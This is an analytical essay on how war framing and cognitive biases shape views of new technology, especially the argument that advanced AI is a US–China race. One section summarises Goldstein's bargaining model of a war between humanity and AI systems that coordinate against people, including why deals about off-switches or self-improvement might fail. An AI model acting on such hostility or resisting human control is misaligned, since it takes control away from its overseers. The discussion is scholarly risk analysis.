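Kahneman and Renshon drew up the list of biases themselves, so their selection may have favoured the argument. Overcoming Bias' *Do Biases Favor Hawks?* quotes their 2007 magazine article, in which they wrote that "All the biases in our list favor hawks". It also reports the journalist Matthew Continetti's reply that many biases favour doves. For example, a leader who dislikes change may put up with an uneasy peace too long, and one who is too hopeful about negotiation may trust an enemy who is lying. Kahneman and Renshon concede the second point, and they wish that more politicians in the 1930s had attributed Hitler's actions to his character instead of the Treaty of Versailles. A fairer test would start from every known bias and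 ask people who had not heard the hypothesis to sort them by whether they favour hawks or doves. By 2009 Kahneman and Renshon were calling the pattern a chance observation and said they had found no deep reason for it.

Overcoming Bias also suggests that overconfidence may serve a country's interests by signaling strength. It might, but a follow-up on the same page is right that a bias is an error about the truth whether or not it is useful.

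*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, *International Organization*, 2022) describes three large experiments that compared individuals with small groups on reactive devaluation, risk seeking in losses, and a tendency to assume that harm was intentional. The groups were about as biased as the individuals, whether they had a leader or decided as equals, and diverse groups did no better than uniform ones. Because governments usually make decisions in groups, this removes one reason for doubting that such biases affect policy, namely that group members would catch each other's errors. It doesn't resolve the complaint about the list, because the experiments tested biases that researchers already associated with hawks.

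Even if Kahneman and Renshon are entirely right, their argument does not explain the fear of the bomber. Their first bias, positive illusions, makes people too confident that they will win. They cite a war game in which the players who attacked without provocation were especially likely to be overconfident, although the effect was statistically significant only among men. But picturing a technology as an irresistible weapon can make people less willing to fight. If Churchill was right about Munich, British ministers were not confident enough.

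### One side's gain as another's loss

War framing should come easily to people prone to zero-sum thinking, the assumption that one party's gain must be another's loss. Chess is zero-sum because one player's win is the other's defeat, but trade and medicine usually are not.

Meegan (2010), in *Zero-Sum Bias*, ran three experiments at a university where teachers marked students against a fixed standard, so one student's high mark didn't reduce anyone else's chances. Participants saw the marks that most of a class had received for a presentation and predicted the next student's. When many students had already done well, participants predicted more low marks, as though high marks were limited. When many had done badly, they did not predict more high marks. People apparently apply zero-sum thinking more to good things than to bad ones, and most people would consider a powerful new technology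 a good thing to have. But the students may also have suspected, with some reason, that teachers limit top marks even when the official rules don't.

A study of buying and selling found a similar result. In *Win-Win Denial*, Johnson, Zhang and Keil (2022) asked participants whether each party to an ordinary purchase was better or worse off afterwards. Participants often denied that both had gained, and they thought buyers less likely to benefit than sellers. Yet a buyer who expected to end up worse off would not have bought. The researchers attribute the mistake partly to people confusing money with wealth, so that whoever ends up with the cash seems to have won. They also think people forget that buyers have reasons for buying.

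Davidai and Tepper (2023), in their review *The Psychology of Zero-Sum Beliefs*, conclude that people hold these beliefs more strongly when they feel threatened, when resources seem scarce or when something stops them from thinking carefully. A tense military rivalry can create all three conditions. People might therefore see the same machine as a prize when two countries are on bad terms and as a product when relations are good. This is a guess, since the experiments above dealt with marks and purchases, but it could be tested.

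Some contests over technology are zero-sum. Two hostile air forces can't both control the same sky. But both countries can gain from other uses of aircraft, such as carrying passengers and post, so it would be a mistake to treat those as zero-sum too.

### Arguing from the last war

People judge what a new technology will do by looking for something to compare it with, and wars are easy to remember. Jervis (1976), in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, argues that people learn most from events they lived through, especially early in adult life, and from events with large consequences for their country. A major war has such consequences, and many people live through it as young adults. He adds that people pay more attention to what happened than to why it happened, so they apply an event's lessons to situations where its causes are absent. This fits the officials who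 based their casualty rate on a few bad nights in 1917–18.

*Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992) traces such reasoning in American leaders' decisions about how to fight in Vietnam in 1965. Many of these leaders compared Vietnam with Korea, which suggested that the United States could save the South from the North, but also that China might enter the war. In 1950 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, had thought that China could not possibly feel threatened by American-led forces advancing towards its border. China then sent almost 800,000 troops, according to Kahneman and Renshon, who treat this as a case of the illusion of transparency. Khong argues that the memory of China's intervention helps to explain why President Johnson chose gradual escalation in Vietnam over a heavier attack. George Ball, the official who argued hardest against escalation, instead compared the war with France's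 defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954.

Leaders may cite history only to defend what they have already decided. Khong answers that the same comparisons appear in records of private discussions, where officials had less need to impress the public. This is good evidence that analogies affected the decision, though officials may also have used them to persuade colleagues.

The difficulty for war framing is that everyone in these discussions was already deciding about a war, so they naturally compared it with other wars. Someone thinking about a new technology has a wider choice of comparisons. In the 1930s, a person could have compared future aeroplanes with railways or steamships. Jervis gives a reason to expect that the last war would come to mind first, but his evidence comes from diplomacy. The last war also doesn't always suggest total war, since Johnson's advisers learned from Korea to keep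 the next one limited.

### Which machines enter the history books

People who did not live through a war learn about it second-hand, and the histories they read may distort their view of what technology has mostly been used for. The historian David Edgerton argues in *The Shock of the Old* (2006) that histories of technology focus on inventions and neglect the things people kept using. He criticizes histories of war for the same reason. Rockets and atomic bombs dominate accounts of the Second World War, although the German army relied on huge numbers of horses, and more people died making the V-2 rocket than in its attacks.

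A reader of such histories would remember spectacular new weapons better than sewing machines or bicycles, and so might expect the next important technology to be a weapon too. This last step is conjecture, because Edgerton studied what historians write, not what their readers predict.

In *Warfare State* (2005), Edgerton argues that historians of twentieth-century Britain had paid too little attention to military science and industry, so he does not simply hold that histories contain too much war. Armed forces paid for a great deal of research in that century. A history of technology that gives them plenty of space may therefore be accurate, and readers who learn from it that armies take an interest in new machines are right.

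### Preparing for the worst without expecting it

People who focus on the worst case may not be biased. A precaution can be worth taking even if the event it guards against will probably never happen, and simple algebra shows when it is.

Let C be the cost of a precaution, and let L be the loss that it prevents. Without the precaution, the loss occurs with probability p. Someone who takes the precaution pays C for certain. Someone who doesn't will lose L with probability p, which is an average loss of p × L. The precaution is therefore cheaper on average when

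C < p × L, which is the same as p > C/L

Suppose a hospital can buy a backup generator for $50,000, and a long power cut without one would cost it $2 million. The ratio of cost to loss (C/L) is 2.5%, so the generator is worth buying if the chance of a long power cut during its working life is above 2.5%. If the hospital's engineers put the chance at 5%, the average loss without a generator is $100,000, twice the price, so the hospital should buy it even though there is a 95% chance that it will never need it.

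The rule justifies buying the generator, but not saying that a power cut is likely. The hospital would buy the same generator if the chance were 60%, so an outsider can't tell from the purchase what its managers believe. Similarly, a government's order for ambulances or weapons is weak evidence that its officials exaggerate the danger. Any probabilities they stated would be better evidence. The mistake is to conclude from the preparations that the danger must be probable, as some British departments seem to have done with the bombing forecasts.

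The rule also assumes that the precaution works. If the generator fails to start half the time, it prevents only half the average loss, and the threshold doubles to 5%. C also has to include side effects, such as British hospitals turning patients away in 1940 to keep beds free for air-raid casualties.

Precautions against other people can provoke the harm they are meant to guard against. Buying weapons can frighten a rival and make a war more likely, whereas buying a generator doesn't cause power cuts. If weapons would cut a country's losses in a war by 40% but double the chance of war, they raise its average loss by 20% (0.6 × 2 = 1.2), before counting their price. Kahneman and Renshon similarly warn that planning for the worst case often helps to bring it about.

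The rule isn't much help when the loss is enormous. If L is a million times C, any probability above one in a million justifies the precaution, and nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented kind of war that finely. The rule can then justify almost any precaution, including contradictory ones, such as building a dangerous technology before the enemy does and agreeing that nobody will build it. Choosing between them requires estimating how each would change the probability of war, which is where a bias towards thinking of war could do the most damage.

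### What a direct test would look like

None of these studies directly tests whether people see new technologies as weapons. The experimenters asked about climate policy, disease, crime, peace offers and university marks, and the historians studied people who were already thinking about war.

To test whether conflict comes to mind first, experimenters could describe an unfamiliar technology in neutral words and ask people, before mentioning war, what its main uses will be in twenty years. Counting the answers that involve weapons would show how readily people think of conflict, but not whether they were wrong, since some technologies do become weapons. To check accuracy, the experimenters could use real technologies from the past, disguised so that participants would not recognise them, and compare the answers with what happened. If participants expected weapons from mostly civilian inventions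 far more often than they overlooked real weapons, their errors would lean toward weapons, and a signed error would measure that bias.

The same experiment could separate bias from prudence. The experimenters could ask people how likely the technology is to be used in a major war, and then how much a government should spend to guard against that. Someone who gives a low probability and still wants to spend heavily may just be following the C/L rule. If war framing is distorting people's expectations, the probabilities themselves should be too high.

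## The argument that advanced AI is a race to be won

Many people who write about advanced AI describe it as a prize that either the United States or China will win. Others imagine a war between humanity and AI itself. Both descriptions are examples of war framing, which doesn't make either of them false. The race argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The first country to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain a decisive and lasting advantage.
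2. A rival will build it whatever one's own country does.
3. The rival's victory would be worse than the risks of hurrying.
4. One's own country should therefore go faster.

### Two conclusions from the same rivalry

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and make many years of progress in about one, producing superintelligence, or AI far better than people at almost all mental work. A country that got there a few months before its rival might then have weapons decades ahead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes his claim that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and his call for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power supply. He also argued that a lead would help with safety, because a country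 comfortably ahead could slow down at the most dangerous stage, while one in a close race could not.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also say that superintelligence could be decisive and that states will compete over it, but they warn against openly racing to build it first. A rival that expected to lose everything would have good reason to sabotage the leader's project, first with spies and cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. They call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They recommend that the United States deter bids for dominance, keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and compete in areas such as making chips and drones. Two months earlier, according to Transformer, Wang had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America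 Must Win the AI War".

Their argument uses the first premise against the conclusion, because the more decisive an advantage would be, the more dangerous it is for a country to be seen pursuing it. But such deterrence works only if each country can tell how close the other is to gaining that advantage. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, pointed out in an October 2025 interview with Rodriguez that a government can count a rival's aircraft but can't easily tell whose algorithm is better.

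### Whether the first country would stay ahead

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it didn't use that lead to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. A defender of the first premise can answer that AI, unlike a bomb, may be able to design better versions of itself and so widen the lead. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on how much AI speeds up its own development and how quickly armed forces can use the results.

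Scharre doubts that they can do so quickly. He told Rodriguez that in most military revolutions, working out how to use a technology has mattered more than having it first or having the best version. He describes the American and Chinese militaries as competing to adopt AI, not running an arms race, and notes that AI accounts for only about 1% of the American defence budget. That figure understates the national effort, since private companies pay for most of the large AI systems. Scharre's examples, tanks and aeroplanes, may also be an imperfect guide to advanced AI, because a sufficiently capable system might advise people on how to use it.

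Scharre does worry about a race in speed. If one side lets machines make battlefield decisions because they are faster, the other may feel forced to do the same, even if the machines decide badly. Neither side would gain a lasting advantage, and both would have less control over a war.

### Whether the rival would build it anyway

In 2017 China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most of the work people do. But China's main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries. China's economic planners compare AI with electricity and the steam engine. The government has made no concerted attempt to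 pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would probably need.

China has also accepted some delay. Its rules require companies to register their models and test them on thousands of sensitive questions before public release, and a model must answer at least 90% "correctly". Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some companies waited months for approval after the rules took effect in 2023, and that others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. This counts against the idea that China will let nothing slow it down. It is weaker evidence that China would slow down to avoid building dangerous AI, because the rules cover release rather than research and many of the questions test political obedience.

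Aschenbrenner was predicting what China would do once its leaders understood what AI could become. Even if China's strategy omits superintelligence today, the country could still start a crash programme in two years.

Governments have both overestimated and underestimated rivals' programmes. Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb feared that Germany would get one first, but in 1942 Germany had decided against a full-scale effort. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles when it was behind. But in July 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet atomic bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, and the Soviet Union tested one the following month. These cases are famous, so they can't show which error is more common.

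### When hurrying pays

The third premise compares a rival's victory with the risks of haste, and a small invented example shows how it interacts with the second. Score a win for one's own side as 1 and a catastrophe that ruins everyone as 0. Let v be the value of a rival's win, w the chance that one's own side wins if there is no catastrophe, and r the chance of catastrophe. The expected value is then

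(1 − r) × [w + (1 − w) × v]

Suppose r is 5% if nobody hurries and 15% if either side does. Each side has a 50% chance of winning if both go at the same pace, and a 70% chance if it alone hurries.

| Value of the rival's win (v) | Neither hurries | Only we hurry | Both hurry | Only the rival hurries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as catastrophe) | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
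| 0.8 (almost as good as our own) | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

However bad the rival's victory would be, we should hurry if it will hurry whatever we do, and hold back if it would hold back as long as we did. With these numbers, whether we should hurry depends mostly on the second premise, although people who make the race argument usually spend more time on the third. The value of v mainly affects whether an agreement to go slowly would last. In the top two rows, each side gains by secretly breaking the agreement, but in the bottom row neither does, so it could hold if each side trusted the other to see things the same way. Different risks would give different results. For example, if two hurried projects were much more dangerous than one, hurrying might be a mistake even against a rival that would never stop.

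Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, has argued that AI could also reduce the gains from winning. In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he asked what would happen if technology made vastly more resources available. People value each extra unit of wealth less as they get richer, so a country that could have half of an enormous total would gain little by fighting for all of it.

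As an invented example, suppose that two countries have one unit of wealth each and that each doubling of wealth is equally valuable. If AI doubles the total to four units, a country gets one doubling by sharing equally and two by taking everything. Assuming that failure leaves the country where it started, trying to take everything is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 50%. If AI raises the total to 1,000 units, sharing equally brings about nine doublings and taking everything about ten, so the chance of success must be above about 90%. Both thresholds would be higher if failure meant ruin.

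Drexler's argument works for goods whose supply can grow, but two countries can't both be the stronger one, and producing more of everything includes producing more weapons. A government may also try to win because it fears what a dominant rival would do, rather than to gain wealth, so the argument weakens greed as a motive for conflict more than fear.

### How the race story spread

Transformer traces American talk of an AI race to China's 2017 plan, and says companies have since used it for many purposes. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI, Wang's company, argued for more military spending on AI and won large contracts. In 2024 opponents of a Californian bill that would have required safety tests claimed that it would give China the lead. Transformer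 also cites a New Yorker report that OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

Lobbyists have found the race story especially useful against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz arguing that the way to beat China is to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. People who agree on the need to win disagree about how to do it. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wanted tighter controls. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology. Since "winning" can mean either selling chips to China or refusing to, a government can't decide what to do from the race story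 alone.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that talk of a race could be dangerous even if no race existed, because it could push governments to act on fear and developers to neglect safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. One second-hand remark offers a little evidence of this. Samm Sacks, a researcher on China, told Transformer that a participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai had said the opening line of America's AI Action Plan, which announces a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards.

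Transformer's account isn't independent of Ó hÉigeartaigh's, because its author wrote the underlying paper with him. Transformer also discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, appears in the story as a backer of research groups that shaped the chip restrictions. More importantly, a history of who repeated a claim can't show that the claim is false.

### Rivalry and talks at the same time

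Some rivalry is obvious. The United States limits China's access to chips, China has restricted exports of minerals used to make them, and the White House has declared a race. The two governments' statements to each other about AI give some evidence on whether either would ever hold back.

The first talks between the United States and China on AI, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to chip controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, thinks China sees any proposed limit as a trap. In November 2024, however, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

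The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta, who directs a Washington AI policy centre, told the newspaper that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI. But Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, had alarmed both governments. By September they had held a first dialogue, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They had also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

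Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also gives the account from China's state news agency, in which Xi says only that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. Days before the meeting, Washington had moved to tighten its chip restrictions, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures.

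Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may already have achieved nearly as much as the relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said that the United States wanted "strategic stability" with China and was not trying to strangle it, though he still insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). None of this slows the development of AI in either country, but it shows that two governments can compete over chips and still make some agreements about risk. They would have little reason to do so if every gain for one were a loss for the other.

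### Humans at war with AI

The literature also considers war between people and AI systems. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies a standard theory from political science to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as humanity. He starts from the premise that most conflicts don't become violent, because war destroys things that both sides want.

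Suppose A and B are dividing a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the war destroys a fraction d of the pot, and A wins the rest with probability p. War is then worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. If each has an even chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the pot, fighting is worth 0.4 to each, so both would prefer any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. Goldstein thinks humans and AI might still fail to reach such a deal.

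The two sides, A and B, might disagree about who would win. If war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over, no deal is possible when A's estimate of its own chances is more than 25 percentage points above B's estimate of A's chances. A disagreement that large is plausible because nobody has fought such a war and nobody can measure AI's abilities well. Some people may also refuse to believe that AI could win.

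Even if both sides agreed on the odds of winning a war, those odds could change. AI systems may become much stronger in a short time, and they couldn't credibly promise not to use that strength. Imagine two periods with a pot of 1 in each. War destroys a fifth of what is at stake, and the winner of an early war takes what remains of both pots. The AI has a 10% chance of winning now and would have a 90% chance later. By attacking now, humans can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44. If they keep the peace, the AI can offer them at most the whole first pot. In the second period it would fight if offered less than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which leaves humans at most 0.28. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.28 to humans, so they do better by attacking. If the AI's later chance were only 50%, peace could be worth up to 1.6, and a deal would be possible. This is why Goldstein worries most about sudden jumps in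 ability. Agreements about an off-switch or about whether AI may improve itself would be especially hard to reach, because the agreement itself would shift power.

Goldstein thinks a war between humans and AI could easily become total. In his example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by showing restraint only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies can limit a war by using focal points, obvious stopping places such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians, because each side has something similar to lose. AI systems may have no civilians or cities for humans to spare in return, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

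The theory was built for states, and AI may differ from a state in important ways. People can retrain AI and decide how much computing power it gets, at least for a while, which a state can't do to its enemy. Several of Goldstein's own proposals, such as limiting how fast AI improves, rely on this control. His argument also depends on AI systems acting together against humanity. He describes how they might do so through strikes, shared funds or something like a government, but AI systems working for rival countries or companies might just as easily side with their owners and fight each other.

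Goldstein says that the theory doesn't apply once AI is dramatically stronger than humanity, since people don't bargain with ants. In his model, faster growth in AI's power makes war more likely, but it also shortens the period in which the model applies. He also suggests that AI systems may care little about land or other physical resources, which would make a war harder to limit but would also give the two sides less to fight over. His argument is best read as a conditional claim that if AI systems become hostile, organised and roughly our equals, the usual reasons for peace may fail. It gives little help in estimating how likely those conditions are.

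### Experiments on how people hear about AI

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the closest test of race framing, a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Some participants first read one of three short news articles. One urged America to stay ahead of China, another quoted Elon Musk's warning that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and the third gave a similar warning and quoted Stephen Hawking on the good of all people. All participants then said whether America should invest more in military AI and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China.

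Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27%. The Hawking article contained the same warning but had no clear effect, which makes the result harder to trust. Three articles and two questions gave six comparisons, and if these were independent, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time. All participants, including those who read no article, were also told that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The survey therefore measured only how further arguments affect people who have already heard about a race, rather than the effect of the idea itself.

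The answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05). If most people had seen beating China and working with it as alternatives, those who favoured one policy would have tended to reject the other.

Other experiments show that framing can change opinions about AI, but their messages weren't about conflict. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), Brodeur, Cook and Valenta gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. Positive messages reduced support for regulating AI and negative ones increased it. For *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues, tested messages about bias in AI systems on 7,867 American adults in three rounds of surveys.

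In an informal online pilot, about half of the 42 volunteers first imagined being an American president whose advisers recommended attacking China over an AI breakthrough. They then rated four kinds of American–Chinese cooperation in the next century as 5 to 9 percentage points more likely than the other volunteers did. This is weak evidence. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 21 would be almost 8 points, so gaps of this size could easily be due to chance. The volunteers also came from a single online community unusually interested in AI.

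Poll results on AI leadership depend heavily on how the question is asked. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* asked people to rate how important leadership was to the national interest. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* made voters choose between leadership and safety, and in April 2026 most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Someone could consistently call leadership crucial and still prefer stricter rules because they value safety more.

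### Telling a real rivalry from a biased picture of one

"The United States and China are competing over advanced chips" is true and easy to check. "The United States must win the AI war" also implies that there is a single finish line, that coming second would be ruinous, and that China can't be persuaded to slow down. People often use strong evidence of the competition to support these further claims, for which they may have very little evidence.

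To test the larger claim, its supporters would have to say in advance what they expect the rival to do. If China is racing to superintelligence, they should expect its government to start pooling computing power and funding very large training projects, and to refuse any limit that would slow its best models. If China mainly wants to adopt AI, they should expect more of the money to go toward using it in factories and hospitals. Repeated overestimates of China's effort would then suggest that war framing had distorted expectations, while repeated underestimates would suggest that the critics were biased.

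Kahneman and Renshon described a tendency to explain away a rival's friendly acts. It could bias this test by leading people to see each chip restriction as proof of a race and each agreement as a trick. A critic who takes a summit as proof that there is no race makes the opposite mistake, since the Shenzhen agreement has no known means of enforcement.

The hardest thing to learn is whether the rival would hold back if one's own country did, and small agreements can test this at little risk. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the new channel might require a warning when an AI agent breaks into computers in either country. Such break-ins have already happened, so the two governments may soon have a chance to show whether they will report one that embarrasses them.

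## Optimism about oneself, one's projects and technology

A government that races to build superintelligence must expect someone to succeed soon, so the argument for racing depends on optimism about the technology as well as pessimism about the rival. Psychologists have mostly studied optimism bias in people's expectations about their own lives and projects, and much less in their expectations about technology. Someone can be optimistic about one of these and not the others. For example, a programmer may underestimate her own risk of heart disease but allow plenty of time for her next project and expect little from AI. Evidence that people are too optimistic about their health is therefore only weak evidence that they are too optimistic about technology.

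### Being luckier than average

Weinstein (1980), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates'. On the whole, they rated their chances above average for good events and below average for bad ones.

Many later studies used the same method, asking people to rate their own chance of an event from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely). One person's answer can't show a mistake, because that person may be safer than most. But a group can't be safer than its own average, so its answers should average zero. For bad events, the average answer is usually negative, and researchers took this as evidence of optimism.

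Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, a critique that reuses Weinstein's title, showed that people with no bias at all could produce the same result. Suppose that 5 in 100 people will get a disease and that all 100 know their fate. The 95 who will stay healthy correctly say that their risk is below average, and each chooses a modest −1. The other five choose +3, the highest answer available. The group's average is

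(5 × 3 + 95 × −1) / 100 = −0.8

The group looks optimistic even though everyone in it is right. For the answers to average zero, each of the five would have to answer +19, but the scale stops at +3. Real people don't know whether they will get a disease, but smokers and people with a family history know something about their risk, which is enough to produce a weaker version of the same effect.

A longer scale would only partly solve the problem. A random sample of 25 people from this population would include 1.25 future patients on average, but it has a 64% chance of including one or none. Most small studies would therefore include too few people with bad news to report.

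People also tend to overestimate rare risks, which can make them look optimistic too. Suppose everyone believes 10% of people will get the disease, when the true figure is 5%. A test comes back positive for 80% of those who will get it and 20% of those who won't. By Bayes' rule, a person who starts from 10% should estimate their own risk at about 31% after a positive result and 2.7% after a negative one. Because the disease is rarer than they think, only 23% test positive, and their estimates of their own risk average 9.2%. They overestimate the risk of the disease, but on average they still rate their own risk below the 10% they believe is average.

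If statistics cause the pattern, people should look pessimistic about rare good events, since most of them correctly expect to miss out. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) found this pessimism in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*. Once they accounted for how common an event was, its desirability did not help predict people's answers. They also point out that Weinstein's good events included owning a home and living past eighty, which are fairly common.

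They then ran experiments that avoided the comparison scale. In one, 200 people were told about a game in which a player draws a counter from a bag of six, one of them red, and puts it back, four times in all. Some participants estimated their own chance of drawing red at least once, which would lose them £5 they had just received. Others estimated the same chance for another player. The true chance was 52%. Participants showed no sign of optimism, which would have meant lower estimates when their own money was at stake. The set-up may not have worked, since those playing for their own money did not say that losing would affect them more. In a repeat that made it clearer who owned the £5, people judged a loss more likely for themselves than for someone else.

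The games tested the prospect of losing £5, which is much less serious than having a heart attack. Harris and colleagues also accept that people might be biased in how they look for information about real dangers, which the games did not test. The original pattern may still reflect a mistake, caused by inattention rather than hope, if people think about their own low chances of a rare event and forget that everyone else's are low too. The statistical objection shows only that the comparison method can't detect optimism, so people may still be optimistic.

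### Good news and bad news

The neuroscientist Tali Sharot and her colleagues use a different task, which measures how people change their minds. Participants estimate their chance of experiencing each of 80 bad events, learn how often it happens to people like them, and then estimate again. If the burglary rate is 30%, it is good news to someone who guessed 40% and bad news to someone who guessed 20%. In many experiments, people changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news. If they do this in ordinary life, giving them accurate statistics won't eliminate their optimism.

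Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) argued in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* that perfectly rational people could show the same asymmetry. Suppose a woman has good reason to think that her odds of being burgled are half the usual odds. If she thinks the general rate is 40%, she should put her own risk at 25%. If she then learns that the rate is 30%, she should lower her estimate by 7.4 points, to 17.6%. If she had first thought the rate was 20%, learning that it is 30% should raise her estimate by only 6.5 points, from 11.1% to 17.6%. She was wrong about the rate by ten points in both cases, but it is rational for her to change her estimate more after the good news.

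The effect reverses for someone with worse odds than usual, so the objection depends on how people rate themselves. Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, replied that Shah and colleagues had simulated people who mostly thought themselves safer than average, with odds averaging 0.7 times the usual ones. The average was 1.12 in their own data and 1.55 in another laboratory's. These averages can mislead, because two people with half and twice the usual odds balance each other, yet their ratios average 1.25. More convincingly, Garrett and Sharot compared their 32 participants' answers with what a rational person would have said, and found that participants strayed further from those rational answers after bad news than after good news.

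The critics also said that the task can misclassify good news as bad. A man may put his own chance of being robbed at 10% but the chance for people like him at 40%. If he learns that the rate is 30%, the task counts this as bad news because 30% is above 10%, even though it is below the 40% he estimated for people like him. Garrett and Sharot answer that two earlier studies asked for both estimates and still found the bias, because few cases were misclassified.

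Shah and colleagues had also found that people responded more to bad news about good events, the opposite of optimism. Garrett and Sharot attribute this result to the events and statistics used. Some events were near certainties, such as going to a friend's birthday party, and Shah and colleagues had made up the statistics for the good events. Most of the rates were also low. When rates are low, people's first guesses have more room to be too high than too low, so their estimates can fall further than they can rise. In simulations with random guesses, this alone produced apparent optimism about bad events and apparent pessimism about good ones every time. Garrett and Sharot then tested people on everyday events with rates that centred on 50%, and found optimism about both good and bad events.

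The same arithmetic could have exaggerated optimism in earlier studies of rare bad events. Garrett and Sharot maintain that those studies either had equally large errors in both directions or corrected for the difference.

Since Sharot helped to create the task, independent results are especially useful. In *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?*, Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues (2022) found that when the events were bad, healthy people responded more to good news than to bad news, while people with depression did not. The results for good events were inconclusive. The researchers included Punit Shah, who led the 2016 critique.

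Burton and colleagues (2022) raised another challenge when they reported the same asymmetry for neutral events, where people have nothing to hope for. *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* describes a failed attempt to reproduce their result. Both sides have now found that people respond more to good news than to bad news about dangers in their own lives, but they still disagree about whether wishful thinking causes this.

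An earlier finding by the same defenders may be more relevant to forecasts about technology. In *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, Garrett and Sharot (2014) asked people about risks to the population as well as to themselves. People's prior beliefs could explain the asymmetry for the population, and only the asymmetry about the self held up as a bias. Forecasts about AI are usually about the world, so this research gives little reason to expect the public to discount bad news about AI, though someone whose career depends on it might.

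### Why projects run late

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate the time or cost of a project despite knowing that similar ones overran. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students when they would finish their honours theses. The students predicted 34 days on average, or 49 if everything went as badly as it could. They took 56 days on average, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted.

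This is stronger evidence of optimism than Weinstein's because it compares people's forecasts with their own results, so Harris and Hahn's objection doesn't apply. The students had also missed deadlines before and could have used that experience when making their forecasts.

Further experiments in the same paper suggest why they didn't. When students thought aloud while predicting, they mostly described how they would do the work and said little about how earlier work had gone. When the researchers made students connect past experience with the current task, the students stopped underestimating how long it would take. People who predicted someone else's finishing time tended to overestimate it. This contrast suggests that the optimism comes partly from thinking about one's own plan.

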